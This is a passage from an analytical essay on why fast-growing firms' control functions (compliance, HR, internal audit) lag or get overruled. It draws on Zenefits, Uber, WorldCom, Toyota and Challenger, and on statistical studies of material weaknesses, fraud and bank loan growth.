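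- *Engineering*: challenging work, hiring for specific skills, and control by peers.
- *Star*: challenging work, hiring elite people for their potential, and a great deal of autonomy.
- *Commitment*: family-like loyalty, hiring for cultural fit, and control by peers.
- *Bureaucracy*: challenging work, hiring for specific skills, and formal procedures.
- *Autocracy*: pay, hiring for specific skills, and direct supervision by the boss.

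They then asked the current chief executive the same questions and counted how many of the three elements had changed. Firms that had changed more elements had higher turnover. Their simplest equation implies that annual turnover was about 14 percentage points higher at a firm that changed all three elements than at a firm that changed none. (The paper gives 3.9 points because it squares the effect instead of comparing the squared predictions.) Growth was a much less reliable predictor. It raised turnover in some versions of the analysis, but the size and significance of the effect depended on which firms and other factors the researchers included.

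The people who left after such changes seem to have been mostly veterans. With recent turnover held constant, for each element changed, the share of staff who had been there six months or less was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share who had been there at least five years was 4.6 points lower. Baron and colleagues call this "old guard disenchantment," but they inferred it from the mix of staff who remained and did not track who left.

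A firm that introduces formal procedures to contain its hazards may drive away the people who know those hazards best. Such procedures, along with specialist checkers, are a large part of what the Stanford researchers mean by bureaucracy, and moving to bureaucracy from another model generally raised turnover. Rigoglioso (2007), reporting on the project's final study, writes that bureaucratic models work better as a firm gets larger, but that firms that changed the founder's model at some point were three times as likely to fail.

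The obvious solution is to start with formal controls. Turnover at firms that started as bureaucracies and stayed that way was not measurably higher than in any other stable group. One founder, whose firm had low turnover, had installed systems fit for a far larger company and written an employee handbook in the first year. Few founders did anything similar. *Yes, Silicon Valley, Sometimes You Need More Bureaucracy*, from the Benton Institute, reports that only 6.6% of the project's firms had the formal personnel management that is normal elsewhere, and that start-ups often neglect channels for reporting misbehaviour.

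The Stanford researchers could not date the changes, so high turnover may sometimes have led a firm to change its model. The typical firm they studied had only about 40 employees, too few for most of the control functions discussed here. They measured turnover, revenue and survival, which do not show whether anyone missed a danger.

### Toyota's apology

Toyota is probably the best-known example of a company that blamed growth for its safety problems. It passed General Motors in 2008 to become the world's largest carmaker. By February 2010, according to *'I Am Deeply Sorry,' Toyota Chief Tells US Congress*, Toyota had recalled more than eight million vehicles over a risk of sudden acceleration, and reports had linked the defects to at least 39 deaths.

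Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, told a committee of the House of Representatives that the company had "pursued growth over the speed at which we were able to develop our people" (WBUR, *Toyota CEO Apologizes For Recall, Accidents*, 2010). In his prepared testimony, he said that Toyota had traditionally put safety first, then quality, then volume (Toyota, 2010). He admitted that these "priorities became confused" and that the company had become less able to stop and make improvements (IndustryWeek, *Toyota Chief Admits Expansion 'Too Quick'*, 2010).

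Later investigations confirmed some of the defects but did not test this explanation. Many drivers and lawmakers suspected the electronic throttle. Toyota maintained that the system had redundant safeguards and would cut engine power if something went wrong, as it recounts in *Section 3. Recommitment to Quality*. NASA engineers examined the system for the US Department of Transportation and in 2011 reported no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous accelerations, though they did not claim to have proved that one was impossible. The confirmed causes were mechanical. Accelerator pedals could stick, and floor mats could trap them. The department thought the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal in many other cases.

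None of this shows that inexperienced staff designed the pedals or the mats. In 2014 Toyota paid $1.2 billion to settle a US criminal investigation and admitted that it had misled customers about both problems. When it misled them, people inside the company knew of the danger and did not act on it properly, a failure that more training for new engineers would not have fixed.

Toyoda's testimony is still useful evidence, because he knew the company well and was criticising its recent strategy. But he had been president only since June 2009, so most of the growth he regretted had happened under his predecessors. Admitting that Toyota had grown too fast was also easier than admitting a fault in the electronics. Toyota's sales had been growing by less than 10% in most years, far below hypergrowth. If the company did grow faster than it could develop its people, even modest growth was enough,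 perhaps because Toyota's methods take so long to learn.

### Fresh eyes and experienced hires

Newcomers can also make a firm safer. Veterans get used to hazards that have not yet caused an accident, and a new employee may ask why an alarm is always switched off. *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination* notes that some turnover may be healthy in knowledge-based work, for instance because it lets a firm replace poor performers. In the banking cases, outsiders often saw the problem clearly, which gives some support to the value of newcomers. The independent expert who disagreed with so many of the Monzo reviewers' decisions had no history at the bank, but was a specialist with a mandate to look for mistakes. A new graduate in a team of other new graduates has nothing to compare the firm's practices with.

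The case for hiring experienced people is stronger. In the Italian data, men with more than five years in the same industry had 7.6 injuries per 100 person-years in their first six months at a new employer, compared with 12.4 for men with less than a year in the industry. The experienced newcomers' rate was close to the average of 7.2 for workers with over two years in the job. It fell to about 6.2 after two years, so knowing the particular workplace also matters. Bena and colleagues also found that, surprisingly, men with no earlier record in the database had fairly low injury rates. Some of them may have had experience that the database did not cover, such as public-sector work.

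By these figures, a firm that doubled its workforce by hiring only industry veterans would have an injury rate of about 7.6, lower than the 8.0 of the slow-growing firm with an ordinary mix of recruits. The share of staff with under a year's tenure therefore overstates dilution at a firm that hires experienced people. Few firms in a new industry can hire this way, because hardly anyone has five years' experience in it.

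Outsiders can bring in whole systems as well as their own skills. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors formed a joint venture called NUMMI at one of GM's worst American plants, where 20 years of conflict between union and management had led to strikes, absenteeism and poor quality. National Academies' *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997) describes how Toyota's production methods transformed the plant's culture. NUMMI rehired much of the old workforce, so the improvement came largely from new methods and managers. However, NUMMI was a fresh start at a troubled plant, and its managers did not have to change the system while the workforce doubled.

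Experienced hires often meet resistance at fast-growing firms. Moedt and colleagues report that early employees may see them as intruders who missed the hard years, and that employees who joined partly to avoid bureaucracy may resent the structure the new hires bring. The new hires also have to unlearn habits that suited their old employer. According to research cited in the review, successful firms tend to bring in executives with large-company experience before the growth arrives, so both sides have time to adjust.

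## How control functions lose the power to stop things

An experienced reviewer can recognise a danger and report it clearly but still fail to stop it, because somebody else makes the decision. Managers may also withhold information that would make her object, and she may stop objecting after being overruled often enough.

Hiring more reviewers does little to solve these problems. The invented payments firm described earlier stopped only 101 of 400 bad cases a month. If it hired enough people to review every alert, it would stop 168. If the reviewers also recognised every bad case, it would still stop only 240, because managers would let through 40% of what the reviewers found.

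Even the figure of 240 depends on managers accepting the same share of refusals as the number of refusals grows. If they will tolerate only about 100 blocked customers a month, the extra reviewers achieve nothing. *Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) criticizes companies for too often treating risk management as a matter of compliance, despite the money they invest in it.

### Simons's risk exposure calculator

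Robert Simons of Harvard Business School designed a tool for scoring the dangers that success creates inside a firm. He worked on it for about six years while studying companies that had grown rapidly, according to IT World Canada. In *How Risky Is Your Company?* (1999), he has managers score nine "pressure points" from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Source | Pressure point | Signs of a high score |
|---|---|---|
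| Growth | Pressure for performance | Ambitious goals set from the top, large bonuses, high expectations among investors |
| Growth | Rate of expansion | Operations outgrow the firm's capacity to add people and technology |
| Growth | Inexperience of key employees | Many newcomers, more careless mistakes and customer complaints |
| Culture | Rewards for entrepreneurial risk taking | Much of the business comes from new products, and more deals fail |
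| Culture | Executive resistance to bad news | Executives hear little bad news and have surrounded themselves with "yes men" |
| Culture | Internal competition | Managers rank staff against one another, and those who miss promotion leave |
| Information | Transaction complexity and velocity | Volumes rise quickly and few people understand the deals |
| Information | Gaps in performance measures | Managers struggle to get data and spend their time on emergencies |
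| Information | Decentralised decisions | Important news reaches senior executives too late |

The total runs from 9 to 45. Simons calls 9–20 the safety zone, 21–34 the caution zone and 35 or more the danger zone, though he adds that a firm in the safety zone may be taking too few risks. He also suggests scoring the firm as it was two years earlier and asking people at different levels to score it separately. In his experience, people at the very top are less aware of the risks than those closer to the daily work.

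Success raises the score through most of the nine points. Investors who have seen fast growth expect more of it, expansion brings in inexperienced staff, and rising volumes overload the firm's systems. Managers who would study every figure in a bad year stop looking closely when profits are high. Executives also become less willing to listen to people who talk about obstacles, which affects the authority of control functions most directly. A compliance officer at a thriving firm can't cite poor results to support her objection, as she could at a struggling one, and the person she is trying to stop can cite good results.

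Simons's main example is Kidder Peabody, an investment bank owned by General Electric, which he scores at close to 45. In 1994 the bank uncovered more than $350 million in false profits on bond trader Joseph Jett's desk. Several people close to the desk had questioned the profits, but senior managers had named Jett "man of the year," and the doubters soon went quiet. Jett later said he had never hidden anything from his superiors, who said they had relied on the internal auditors to warn them.

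Simons scored Kidder Peabody after its collapse, when high scores were easy to justify, and he gives no figures on how often high-scoring firms fail. He describes the results as only "directional." The total can also hide a serious problem. A firm that scores 5 for resistance to bad news and 3 for everything else has a total of 29, well inside the caution zone, yet its control staff may be unable to stop anything. The calculator is probably more useful as a checklist than as a total score.

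Simons also advises firms to increase spending on internal controls in step with their growth. This is a sensible way to keep controls from falling behind, but it would not make executives more willing to hear bad news. His advice to declare certain actions off-limits in advance is more relevant to reviewers' authority, because a reviewer can then point to a rule that the executives approved before they had a particular deal to protect.

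### Normalisation of deviance

Sometimes control staff gradually come to accept a danger themselves, so nobody has to overrule them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, had failed in cold weather.

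Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's engineers and managers had agreed, flight by flight, that the risk was acceptable. What had looked like violations followed NASA's own rules, Vaughan told Times Higher Education in *Risk in the rules*. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, describes how she rejected the usual explanation that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overridden their engineers.

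Each time engineers found a problem with the seals, they generally reported it, studied it and made a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty. NASA then formally accepted the remaining risk, and the shuttle flew and came back safely. When the next problem appeared, the engineers compared it with what they had accepted last time instead of with the original design standard. Every harmless breach therefore became the new standard, which could move a long way without anyone making a decision that looked reckless.

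A run of safe flights is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every launch had carried a 2% chance of disaster, the programme would still have had about a 62% chance of completing the first 24 safely.

Engineers warned about the cold before Challenger's final launch, but Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. The managers could have asked instead for data showing that it was safe, but nobody had that data either.

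Normalisation can happen without hypergrowth, as it did at NASA, but growth could speed it up. When most employees have been at a firm for under a year, few remember the original standard. Growth also makes a good record misleading. A payments firm that has skipped a check for 10,000 customers without trouble has learned little about what will happen with a million.

More independent reviewers would help only if they measured each breach against the original standard. The firm therefore has to write that standard down and record every exception to it.

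### The incentive to overrule

The case for expecting growth itself to weaken control staff is mostly about incentives. It has four steps:

1. A fast-growing firm's valuation depends on further growth.
2. When a control function blocks a launch or a sale, the cost is visible immediately.
3. When it lets something dangerous through, the cost comes later, if it comes at all.
4. Executives therefore presume that the launch will go ahead, and anyone who objects has to prove that it is unsafe.

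There is good evidence that valuations depend on growth. O'Reilly's *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley’s favorite growth strategy* notes that the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft were preparing to go public at enormous valuations, reportedly as much as $120 billion for Uber, although neither made a profit. Zenefits, a San Francisco start-up, gave businesses free software for managing staff and earned commissions by selling them health insurance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2017) shows that investors valued Zenefits at $4.5 billion in May 2015, when its annual recurring revenue was a little over $20 million. A valuation of around 200 times revenue makes sense only if revenue is going to grow many times over.

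Valuations can depend on controls as well. After Zenefits disclosed that it had broken insurance laws, it settled with its investors by giving them a larger share of the company, which cut its implied valuation by 56%, to about $2 billion. Before the May 2015 funding round, one investor had asked how many employees lacked licences, and Zenefits had replied that it was "above 90% compliance." Investors evidently cared about controls, but they could see growth much more easily.

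A company can easily see what a refusal costs when it stops a sale. New sales staff at Zenefits sometimes waited weeks or months for a licence after passing the exam, and the company could count every idle day. The cost of blocking a product is harder to see because nobody knows how well it would have sold, though the people who want to launch it will usually have a forecast.

The consequences of an accident are often, but not always, delayed. Zenefits began breaking the rules in 2013 and started paying penalties in 2016, but the fraudulent account at Coinbase did its damage within a day. We should therefore expect the staff who prevent outages and thefts to keep more authority than those who prevent money laundering.

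A delay between a decision and the harm it causes matters more if the decision-maker may have left by the time the harm appears. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told Fortune (2018) that he often warns founders they will probably replace half their management team as the company grows. Suppose a launch would earn $2 million now but has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million accident in three years. The expected loss is $5 million, so the firm should not launch. A manager who discounts the future at 30% a year would value that loss at about $2.3 million, which is still more than the launch would earn. If the manager also has a 50% chance of leaving before the accident, and would bear none of the cost after leaving, the loss to the manager falls to about $1.1 million and the launch looks worthwhile.

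The last step does not follow from the other three. A firm with these incentives could still require whoever proposes a launch to show that it is safe. I think the burden usually falls on the objector because the benefit has been quantified, while the risk is still a matter of opinion. A firm can change this with a rule about who must produce evidence, but the rule would restrain the same executives who would have to adopt it.

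### Zenefits: a workaround from the chief executive

California required would-be insurance brokers to spend 52 hours on an approved course before taking the licensing exam. The online course that Zenefits recommended to its recruits tracked these hours with a timer. In June 2013 Parker Conrad, the company's co-founder and chief executive, gave some of his staff a program he had written, known as "the macro," which kept the timer running when nobody was studying. The SEC found that managers routinely passed it on and helped fix it when it broke, and that about 100 employees received instructions for using it.

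Users still had to pass the exam, and Conrad had studied for more than 52 hours using other materials, so the harm to customers may have been small. But applicants had to certify under penalty of perjury that they had completed the course hours.

Zenefits also let people sell insurance without licences. From February 2014, most of its offer letters made the job conditional on having a licence, but managers did not always enforce this. Staff who had passed the exam often began talking to customers before their licences arrived. The company was selling in all 50 states by the beginning of 2014 but did not require sales staff to get licences for other states until January 2015. It later estimated that employees who may have lacked the proper licence sold nearly 2,000 of about 8,000 policies in California between January 2014 and November 2015.

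Zenefits mostly lacked control staff. Outside lawyers had helped write a handbook that required licences, but the company created the post of chief compliance officer and a team of 12 compliance positions as part of its corrective work, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Stipulation and Waiver* (2016). In the Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *TDCI Levies $62,500 Fine Against Zenefits*, the state's insurance commissioner called compliance under the old leadership "almost an afterthought."

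The SEC concluded that licensing controls had not kept pace with growth. That fits the unlicensed selling better than it fits the macro, which Conrad handed out when the company was about five months old. As the company grew, many more people began using it. In summer 2014 Conrad told his head of sales that staff should stop using the macro, but neither told anyone else, and many new account managers kept receiving it until late 2015. By then it was a normal part of how recruits prepared for the exam.

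The remedy also needed few people. In June 2015 Zenefits changed its sales software so that sales staff could not close a deal without the right licence. One compliance officer could have asked for this in 2013. Stopping the macro would have been harder, because the officer would have had to tell the chief executive to withdraw his own program.

Zenefits did not contest that the facts California alleged were grounds for discipline. It agreed to a $7 million penalty, half of it suspended as long as it stayed compliant. Conrad resigned in February 2016. When the SEC later accused him of negligence, he settled without admitting or denying its findings. He also surrendered his California insurance licence, and Insurance Journal (2018) quotes the state's commissioner calling him "ultimately responsible."

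### Uber: complaints about high performers

Uber's human resources department was supposed to handle misconduct. In February 2017, Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published an account of harassment, discrimination and retaliation at the company. According to CBS News, she wrote that when she reported a man to human resources, she was told he would get only a lecture because he was a "high performer."

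Uber hired the law firm Covington & Burling (2017) to investigate. Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, led the inquiry with fellow partner Tammy Albarrán. Their team held more than 200 interviews and searched databases of more than three million documents. Uber published only the recommendations, saying it needed to protect employees who had complained, so outsiders have to infer the problems from the proposed remedies.

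Some of the remedies suggest lag and dilution. Covington & Burling told Uber to hire more human resources staff, noting that companies of its size averaged about 57 "business partners" (staff who handle personnel matters for particular departments). It also recommended training in investigating complaints and software to track them. Without good records, an investigator may not realize that the same person has been the subject of earlier complaints.

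Others suggest that human resources lacked authority. The lawyers said employees needed to see the department as having "true authority to act," and that leaders should follow through on its recommendations. They advised Uber to consider zero tolerance for proven harassment, with no exceptions for high performers or long-serving employees. Uber's official values could also put an employee who objected to a colleague's conduct at odds with company policy. The lawyers wanted the company to drop several of them, including "Toe-Stepping" and "Let Builders Build," which they said were redundant or had served to justify poor behaviour.

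Covington & Burling's proposals for Uber's board would have given control staff a way to bypass the chief executive, Travis Kalanick. They included more independent directors, an independent chair, and a direct line to the audit committee for compliance staff, the internal auditor or an ombudsman. Uber's *Statement on Covington & Burling Recommendations* (2017) confirms that the board unanimously approved all the recommendations.

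Human resources at Uber was therefore probably both late and overruled. This fits the incentive argument well, because executives would easily notice the loss of a high performer, whereas the harm to the people he harassed did not appear in any figure they watched until Fowler made it public. A second law firm, Perkins Coie, then examined 215 complaints, and Uber had fired 20 people by early June 2017, according to WRAL TechWire. This speed suggests that a lack of authority had been a large part of the problem, although the outside lawyers also added a great deal of capacity.

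### WorldCom: auditors without access

WorldCom, an American telephone company, had internal auditors throughout one of the largest accounting frauds in history, and they eventually exposed it. From 1999 to 2002, the company's accounts included more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, directed the fraud to make WorldCom appear to meet the targets that its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had announced.

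*Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written by three directors who joined the board after the fraud came to light, identified four weaknesses in internal audit. The department reported to Sullivan for many purposes. Until early 2002 it examined only operations and left the accounts to the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. The board's audit committee, which met for three to five hours a year, had little say in what the department examined. The department was also badly understaffed, with 3,111 employees and $1.3 billion of revenue for each internal auditor, compared with 1,639 employees and $408 million at other telecommunications companies.

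By those ratios, WorldCom needed two to three times as many auditors to match its peers. But a larger team probably would not have found the fraud any sooner, because it would have had no more access to the accounting system. In July 2001, when internal audit began a review of what WorldCom paid to carry calls, the controller, David Myers, told the employee in charge of the system's security to keep the auditors out of the area that showed corporate adjustments, and the employee did.

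In May 2002 the auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, first heard of large entries called "prepaid capacity" while reviewing capital spending. Sullivan asked Cooper to delay the audit until the third quarter, but she carried on. One of her managers, Gene Morse, gained access to the computerised journal entries and quickly found the first false one because the amounts were huge round numbers. On June 17 Myers admitted he had nothing to support the entries. WorldCom announced the false accounting on June 25, less than four weeks after the auditors first heard the term.

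Internal audit was still short of staff that spring, but its position had changed. Ebbers had resigned in April, KPMG had replaced Arthur Andersen, and the chairman of the audit committee, Max Bobbitt, supported Cooper against Sullivan. Internal audit had also begun to examine financial matters. These changes came so close together that nobody can say which mattered most, and Cooper's own persistence surely mattered too.

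The burden of proof also shifted to Sullivan. For years, accounting staff had entered adjustments of hundreds of millions of dollars on spoken or emailed instructions. Farrell Malone, the KPMG partner, told Sullivan that even if his accounting theory could be defended, the company had no support for the entries. The board fired Sullivan after he failed to persuade Malone or the audit committee.

Many employees knew or suspected that something was wrong. Yet apparently none took an accounting concern to internal audit before April 2002, in some cases because they believed the department reported directly to Sullivan. Two complained to human resources, which took no action, and both left soon afterwards.

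WorldCom had grown by buying other companies, including one more than two and a half times its size. The bankruptcy examiner, Richard Thornburgh, found that internal controls had not kept up as the company became larger and more complex (The Register, 2002). But the fraud grew as WorldCom's expansion faltered. Its acquisitions had largely ended by early 2000, while Ebbers kept promising investors double-digit growth and the company tied executive bonuses to it. In this case, the greatest pressure on controls came from promises of growth that the company could no longer deliver. If that is typical, control functions may be in more danger just after hypergrowth ends than during it.

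### The case for moving first

Hoffman and the investor Chris Yeh defend very fast growth in their book *Blitzscaling*, their word for techniques that let a company become huge at great speed. *The Blitzscaling Basics* (Hoffman and Yeh, 2019) explains why it often makes sense to put growth ahead of efficiency. Their central reason is that if the first company to reach a large scale will win the market, a rival that waits until everything is in order may lose it for good.

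A founder in that position cannot fix every problem at once and has to leave some unfixed. Hoffman used this reasoning in his Fortune interview to defend the book's advice to "ignore your customers," though he said a company should not always do so. The same reasoning can apply to controls. A start-up of 20 people that builds a full compliance department for a product nobody wants has wasted its money. Regulators may not decide the rules for a new product until people are using it, so a firm that waited for certainty might never launch.

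Hoffman and Yeh do set limits. In the chapter *Responsible Blitzscaling*, they concede that blitzscaling companies can commit the same sins as any other and face particular difficulties even when they try to behave well. In *Thinking about risk*, part of a video course, they distinguish *systemic* risks, where the failure of one part can bring down the whole system, from *non-systemic* ones, which they consider more common and usually tolerable. A failure at a payment network such as Visa could be systemic. VentureBeat reported that Hoffman later gave a broader list, saying a company should deal in advance with anything that could be catastrophic for individuals, threaten its own systems or put a large number of users at risk.

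This defence does not help Zenefits, Uber or WorldCom much, because the rules they broke were already settled. California required 52 hours of study, the law prohibited harassment, and accounting standards did not allow WorldCom's entries. Founders in a hurry have an incentive to confuse acting before rules exist with breaking rules that slow the company down.

The limits also leave a lot to judgement. More than 90% of Zenefits' revenue came from insurance commissions, so anything that put its permission to sell insurance in doubt threatened the whole company. Yet Conrad could have seen the macro as a tolerable risk under these limits, since it endangered nobody's life and could not crash the company's software. The right answer can also change as a firm grows, because a fault that affects a few hundred users one year may affect millions two years later and then fall under Hoffman's own list.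 Somebody has to notice the change and be able to insist on a fix, even if the founder has already decided to leave the fault unfixed.

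## What statistics on firms show, and whether growth is the cause

Zenefits, Uber and WorldCom became famous because something went badly wrong at each. Cases like these can show how a growing firm fails, but not whether growing firms fail more often than others, because few people write about firms that grew quickly without trouble. Comparing failure rates requires large samples that include both firms that failed and firms that did not. Researchers have built several such samples, mostly on accounting, fraud and bank lending, where firms have to publish comparable figures.

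### Growth and accounting weaknesses

Ge and McVay found 261 American companies that disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2004, soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect. The companies described 493 separate deficiencies. Apart from faults in particular accounts, the most common problem was a lack of trained accounting staff. Computer companies, many of them internet and software firms, made up 21.4% of the sample but 13.7% of listed companies. Banks made up 9.2% of the sample and 22.1% of listed companies, probably because a 1991 law already required them to report on their controls every year.

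Ge and McVay then compared these firms with nearly 5,000 others. Firms with foreign-currency dealings had about 65% higher odds of disclosing a weakness than similar firms without them, and firms with more lines of business also had higher odds. The least profitable tenth of firms had about 3.4 times the odds of the most profitable tenth. The number of years a firm had been listed made no measurable difference after adjustment for size and profitability. Ge and McVay did not test growth. A shortage of accountants may mean that hiring lagged behind growth, but it may also mean that a firm lacked money, and the profitability result suggests that many of these firms did.

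Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting*, extended the sample to 779 firms and looked at growth. Firms with material weaknesses tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker and more complex, and more of them were growing rapidly or restructuring. But the pattern depended on the type of weakness. Some weaknesses affect a single account, as when a firm has no check on how it values its stock options, while others affect the whole firm, as when its internal audit department is ineffective. Firms with account-level weaknesses were financially healthy but had complex, diversified and rapidly changing operations. Firms with the more serious firm-wide weaknesses were smaller, younger and financially weaker.

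This makes sense if controls lag behind new kinds of business. A software company that starts selling subscriptions in six countries has to account for foreign taxes, currencies and contracts that are new to it. Until it writes rules for them, its controls over those accounts have a weakness, even if its other controls work well. A firm whose controls are poor throughout has more likely never had the money or the people to build good ones.

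### Which weaknesses come before fraud?

An accounting weakness does harm only when it lets an error or a fraud through. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) examines whether weak controls predict fraud by top managers. It compares auditors' opinions on controls from 2004 to 2007 with frauds that came to light between 2005 and 2010. It counts only frauds revealed after the auditor's opinion, because auditors routinely report a material weakness once a fraud is public.

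Firms with a material weakness were 1.24 percentage points more likely to have a fraud revealed later, an increase equal to about 78% of the average rate. When Donelson and colleagues matched each of these firms with a similar firm that had no reported weakness, the rates were 2.49% for firms with a weakness and 0.92% for the others. Weak controls therefore seem to be a warning sign, but more than 97% of the firms with a weakness had no fraud revealed in the following years.

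Only firm-wide weaknesses predicted fraud, a result that also appears in the version Donelson and colleagues published in 2017. The fraud occurred in the same area as a specific reported weakness in only five cases. A chief financial officer can usually override the control on a single account, so a fault in that control makes little difference to the officer. A weak internal audit department, such as WorldCom's, gives the officer room to falsify any account.

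Growth and rapid change are therefore mainly associated with account-level weaknesses, while fraud follows firm-wide ones. A healthy firm that outgrows some of its accounting procedures is likely to make mistakes, but these studies give little reason to expect its executives to commit fraud as a result. A fast-growing firm that is also young and short of money could have both kinds of weakness. None of these studies tracked the same firms from growth to weakness to fraud, so this conclusion combines two separate results.

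### Newly listed and venture-backed companies

Companies that are about to list their shares disclose material accounting weaknesses far more often than established ones. KPMG's *2024 IPO material weakness study* (2025) covers 122 companies that completed an ordinary initial public offering (IPO) in New York in 2023. Of these, 44% disclosed a material weakness in their registration documents. Among companies already filing annual reports, the figure was 4% to 9% a year from 2021 to 2025, according to KPMG (2026). A lack of accounting resources and expertise contributed to 68% of the weaknesses at the newly listed companies.

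KPMG, which sells help with these problems, did not measure growth. Companies that go public are often growing fast, but they are also young and new to the scrutiny of public markets. The share of newly listed companies with weaknesses was lowest in the boom year of 2021, at 40% of 340 listings, and rose to 58% in 2022, when only 107 companies listed. We would not expect this pattern if rapid growth were the main cause, although the mix of companies probably changed too.

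*Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It covers more than 4,000 American IPOs since 2002 and records which companies faced a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many shareholders, over events in their first two years on the market. It excludes suits that courts dismissed. Among companies with venture capital backing, 8.6% faced such a suit, compared with 3.4% of the rest. For 1,707 companies, the data also include assets and revenue growth around the time of listing.

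Faster-growing companies were only slightly more likely to be sued. Among companies of the same size, in the same industry and year, each extra 100 percentage points of revenue growth went with a rise of roughly one percentage point in the chance of a suit, which averaged 8.1%. The published coefficient is so heavily rounded that the true estimate could be anywhere from half a point to one and a half. Venture backing made a bigger difference, at 4.4 points. Growth had no measurable effect among companies that listed between 2002 and 2012, so the result depends on those that listed later.

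Even this modest estimate may overstate dishonesty. Shareholders usually sue after a share price falls, and prices fall hardest at companies that investors expected to keep growing, so the data could include founders who were honest but too optimistic.

Research on venture capital also gives different results depending on what it measures. Cumming and colleagues found that newly public companies with venture backing disclosed fewer material weaknesses than those without it, but Dyck and colleagues found that the venture-backed companies faced more fraud suits. Both could be true if venture investors push companies to build orderly accounting departments but leave founders free to mislead people. In that case, an orderly accounting department would be weak evidence that anyone could stop the founder.

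### Banks that lent too fast

The strongest statistical evidence against fast growth comes from banking. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016), in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, studied 664 listed American banks from 1973 to 2014, all with at least $2 billion in assets. They sorted the banks by loan growth over three years and then tracked their shares for the next three. Measured against benchmark returns, shares in the fastest-growing quarter of banks did worse than those in the slowest-growing quarter by more than 12 percentage points, and they were more likely to crash.

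At the end of their period of rapid growth, the fast lenders earned a much higher return on assets than the slow lenders and set aside less money for bad loans. Three years later, the fast lenders were setting aside more for bad loans, and their return on assets was lower than the slow lenders' by about a fifth of the average return for all the banks. Stock analysts' forecasts for the fast lenders had been too optimistic.

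Fahlenbrach and colleagues compared banks within the same year, and the result held when they dropped every recession year, so bad economic luck does not explain it. The result became slightly stronger when they compared each bank with itself at other times, so permanently reckless banks cannot explain it either. Growth in assets other than loans did not predict poor returns.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues were less able to explain why the banks made bad loans. The banks may have been too optimistic about their borrowers. Executives may have set targets that pushed loan officers into risks the executives could not see, which would be a failure of control much like those at technology firms. Or the executives may have understood the risks and hidden them to improve short-term results. The researchers also mention work by Berger and Udell, who found that a bank's commercial lending grows faster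 as more time passes since its last wave of bad loans. Berger and Udell suggest that staff forget what a crisis is like and lose the skills they learned in it. This effect resembles dilution but can occur without rapid hiring.

Banks that bought other banks also had poor share returns afterwards, but the later loan losses came mainly from lending that the fast-growing banks had done themselves. A bank that wants to expand its own lending quickly has to attract new borrowers, and the easiest way to do that is to charge too little for the risk. The loans it gets by buying a rival were probably made at an ordinary pace.

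### Weak controls can produce growth

If underpriced loans attract borrowers, poor lending standards cause fast growth. Weak controls can also cause growth at a technology firm. Monzo's light sign-up checks, for example, presumably helped it gain customers.

An invented example shows how much weaker checks could speed up growth. Two payment apps each have 10,000 customers, and each customer attracts an average of 1.5 new applicants a year. At the app with a quick sign-up, 90% of applicants finish it. At the app that asks for more documents, 60% do. The first app grows 2.35-fold a year and the other 1.9-fold, so after four years they have about 305,000 and 130,000 customers. A researcher comparing them would find that the faster-growing firm had weaker checks, even though growth had not weakened them.

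The results on bank mergers only partly settle whether lax standards came before growth or growth weakened controls. If growth strained a bank's controls simply by making it bigger and busier, growth through mergers should also have led to bad loans. It mostly did not, which suggests that lax standards came first. But a merger also brings in loan officers who know their borrowers, so it need not cause lag or dilution. The result is therefore also consistent with the view that growth strains controls.

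The remedy depends on the direction of causation. If a firm grows because its checks are weak, slowing its growth would not fix them, but strengthening them would also slow its growth.

### Youth, complexity, strategy and founders

Fast-growing firms have other things in common that could weaken their controls.

The evidence that youth is the real cause is mixed. Doyle and colleagues found that firms with weaknesses tended to be younger, but Ge and McVay found that age made no difference in their fuller comparison. They measured age by years on the stock market, so their result is weak evidence about the first few years after a firm is founded. Dyck and colleagues found that a start-up's age did not predict fraud.

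Complexity has a stronger link with accounting weaknesses than growth does, but growth often makes firms complex, so the two are not really competing explanations. If a firm becomes complex by expanding into six countries in a year, comparing it only with equally complex firms removes part of the effect of growth. Adjusting for complexity may therefore make growth look less harmful than it is, but without the adjustment, researchers will blame growth for problems at firms that were complex from the start.

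Strategy is harder to separate from growth. *Business Strategy and Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (Newton and Thompson, 2016) distinguishes "prospectors," firms that compete by innovating, from "defenders," which compete by being efficient. The more a firm resembled a prospector, the more likely it was to report material weaknesses and the less likely it was to fix them, even after adjustment for the causes that earlier research had identified. A prospector may accept weak controls so that it can move quickly, whether or not its products succeed and it grows. However, researchers usually identify prospectors from a set of accounting ratios that includes past sales growth, so part of the apparent effect of strategy may be an effect of growth.

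Dyck and colleagues offer the best evidence on founders. Besides the IPOs, they studied nearly 79,000 venture-backed American start-ups founded since 2000 and tried to predict the year a fraud began. Their cases came from regulators, prosecutors, courts and the press, and included some that courts had dismissed, so these are alleged frauds. In an average year, about one start-up in 1,500 began an alleged fraud. The table shows how much this chance differed between otherwise similar start-ups.

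| Difference between start-ups | Difference in the chance that a fraud began, relative to the average |
|---|---|
| Founders or executives control the board | 88% higher |
| Investors own 10 percentage points less of the company | 22% higher |
| The company has one more investor | 8% higher |
| The company has a single founder | 18% higher |
| The company has twice the valuation but has raised the same amount of money | About 190% higher |

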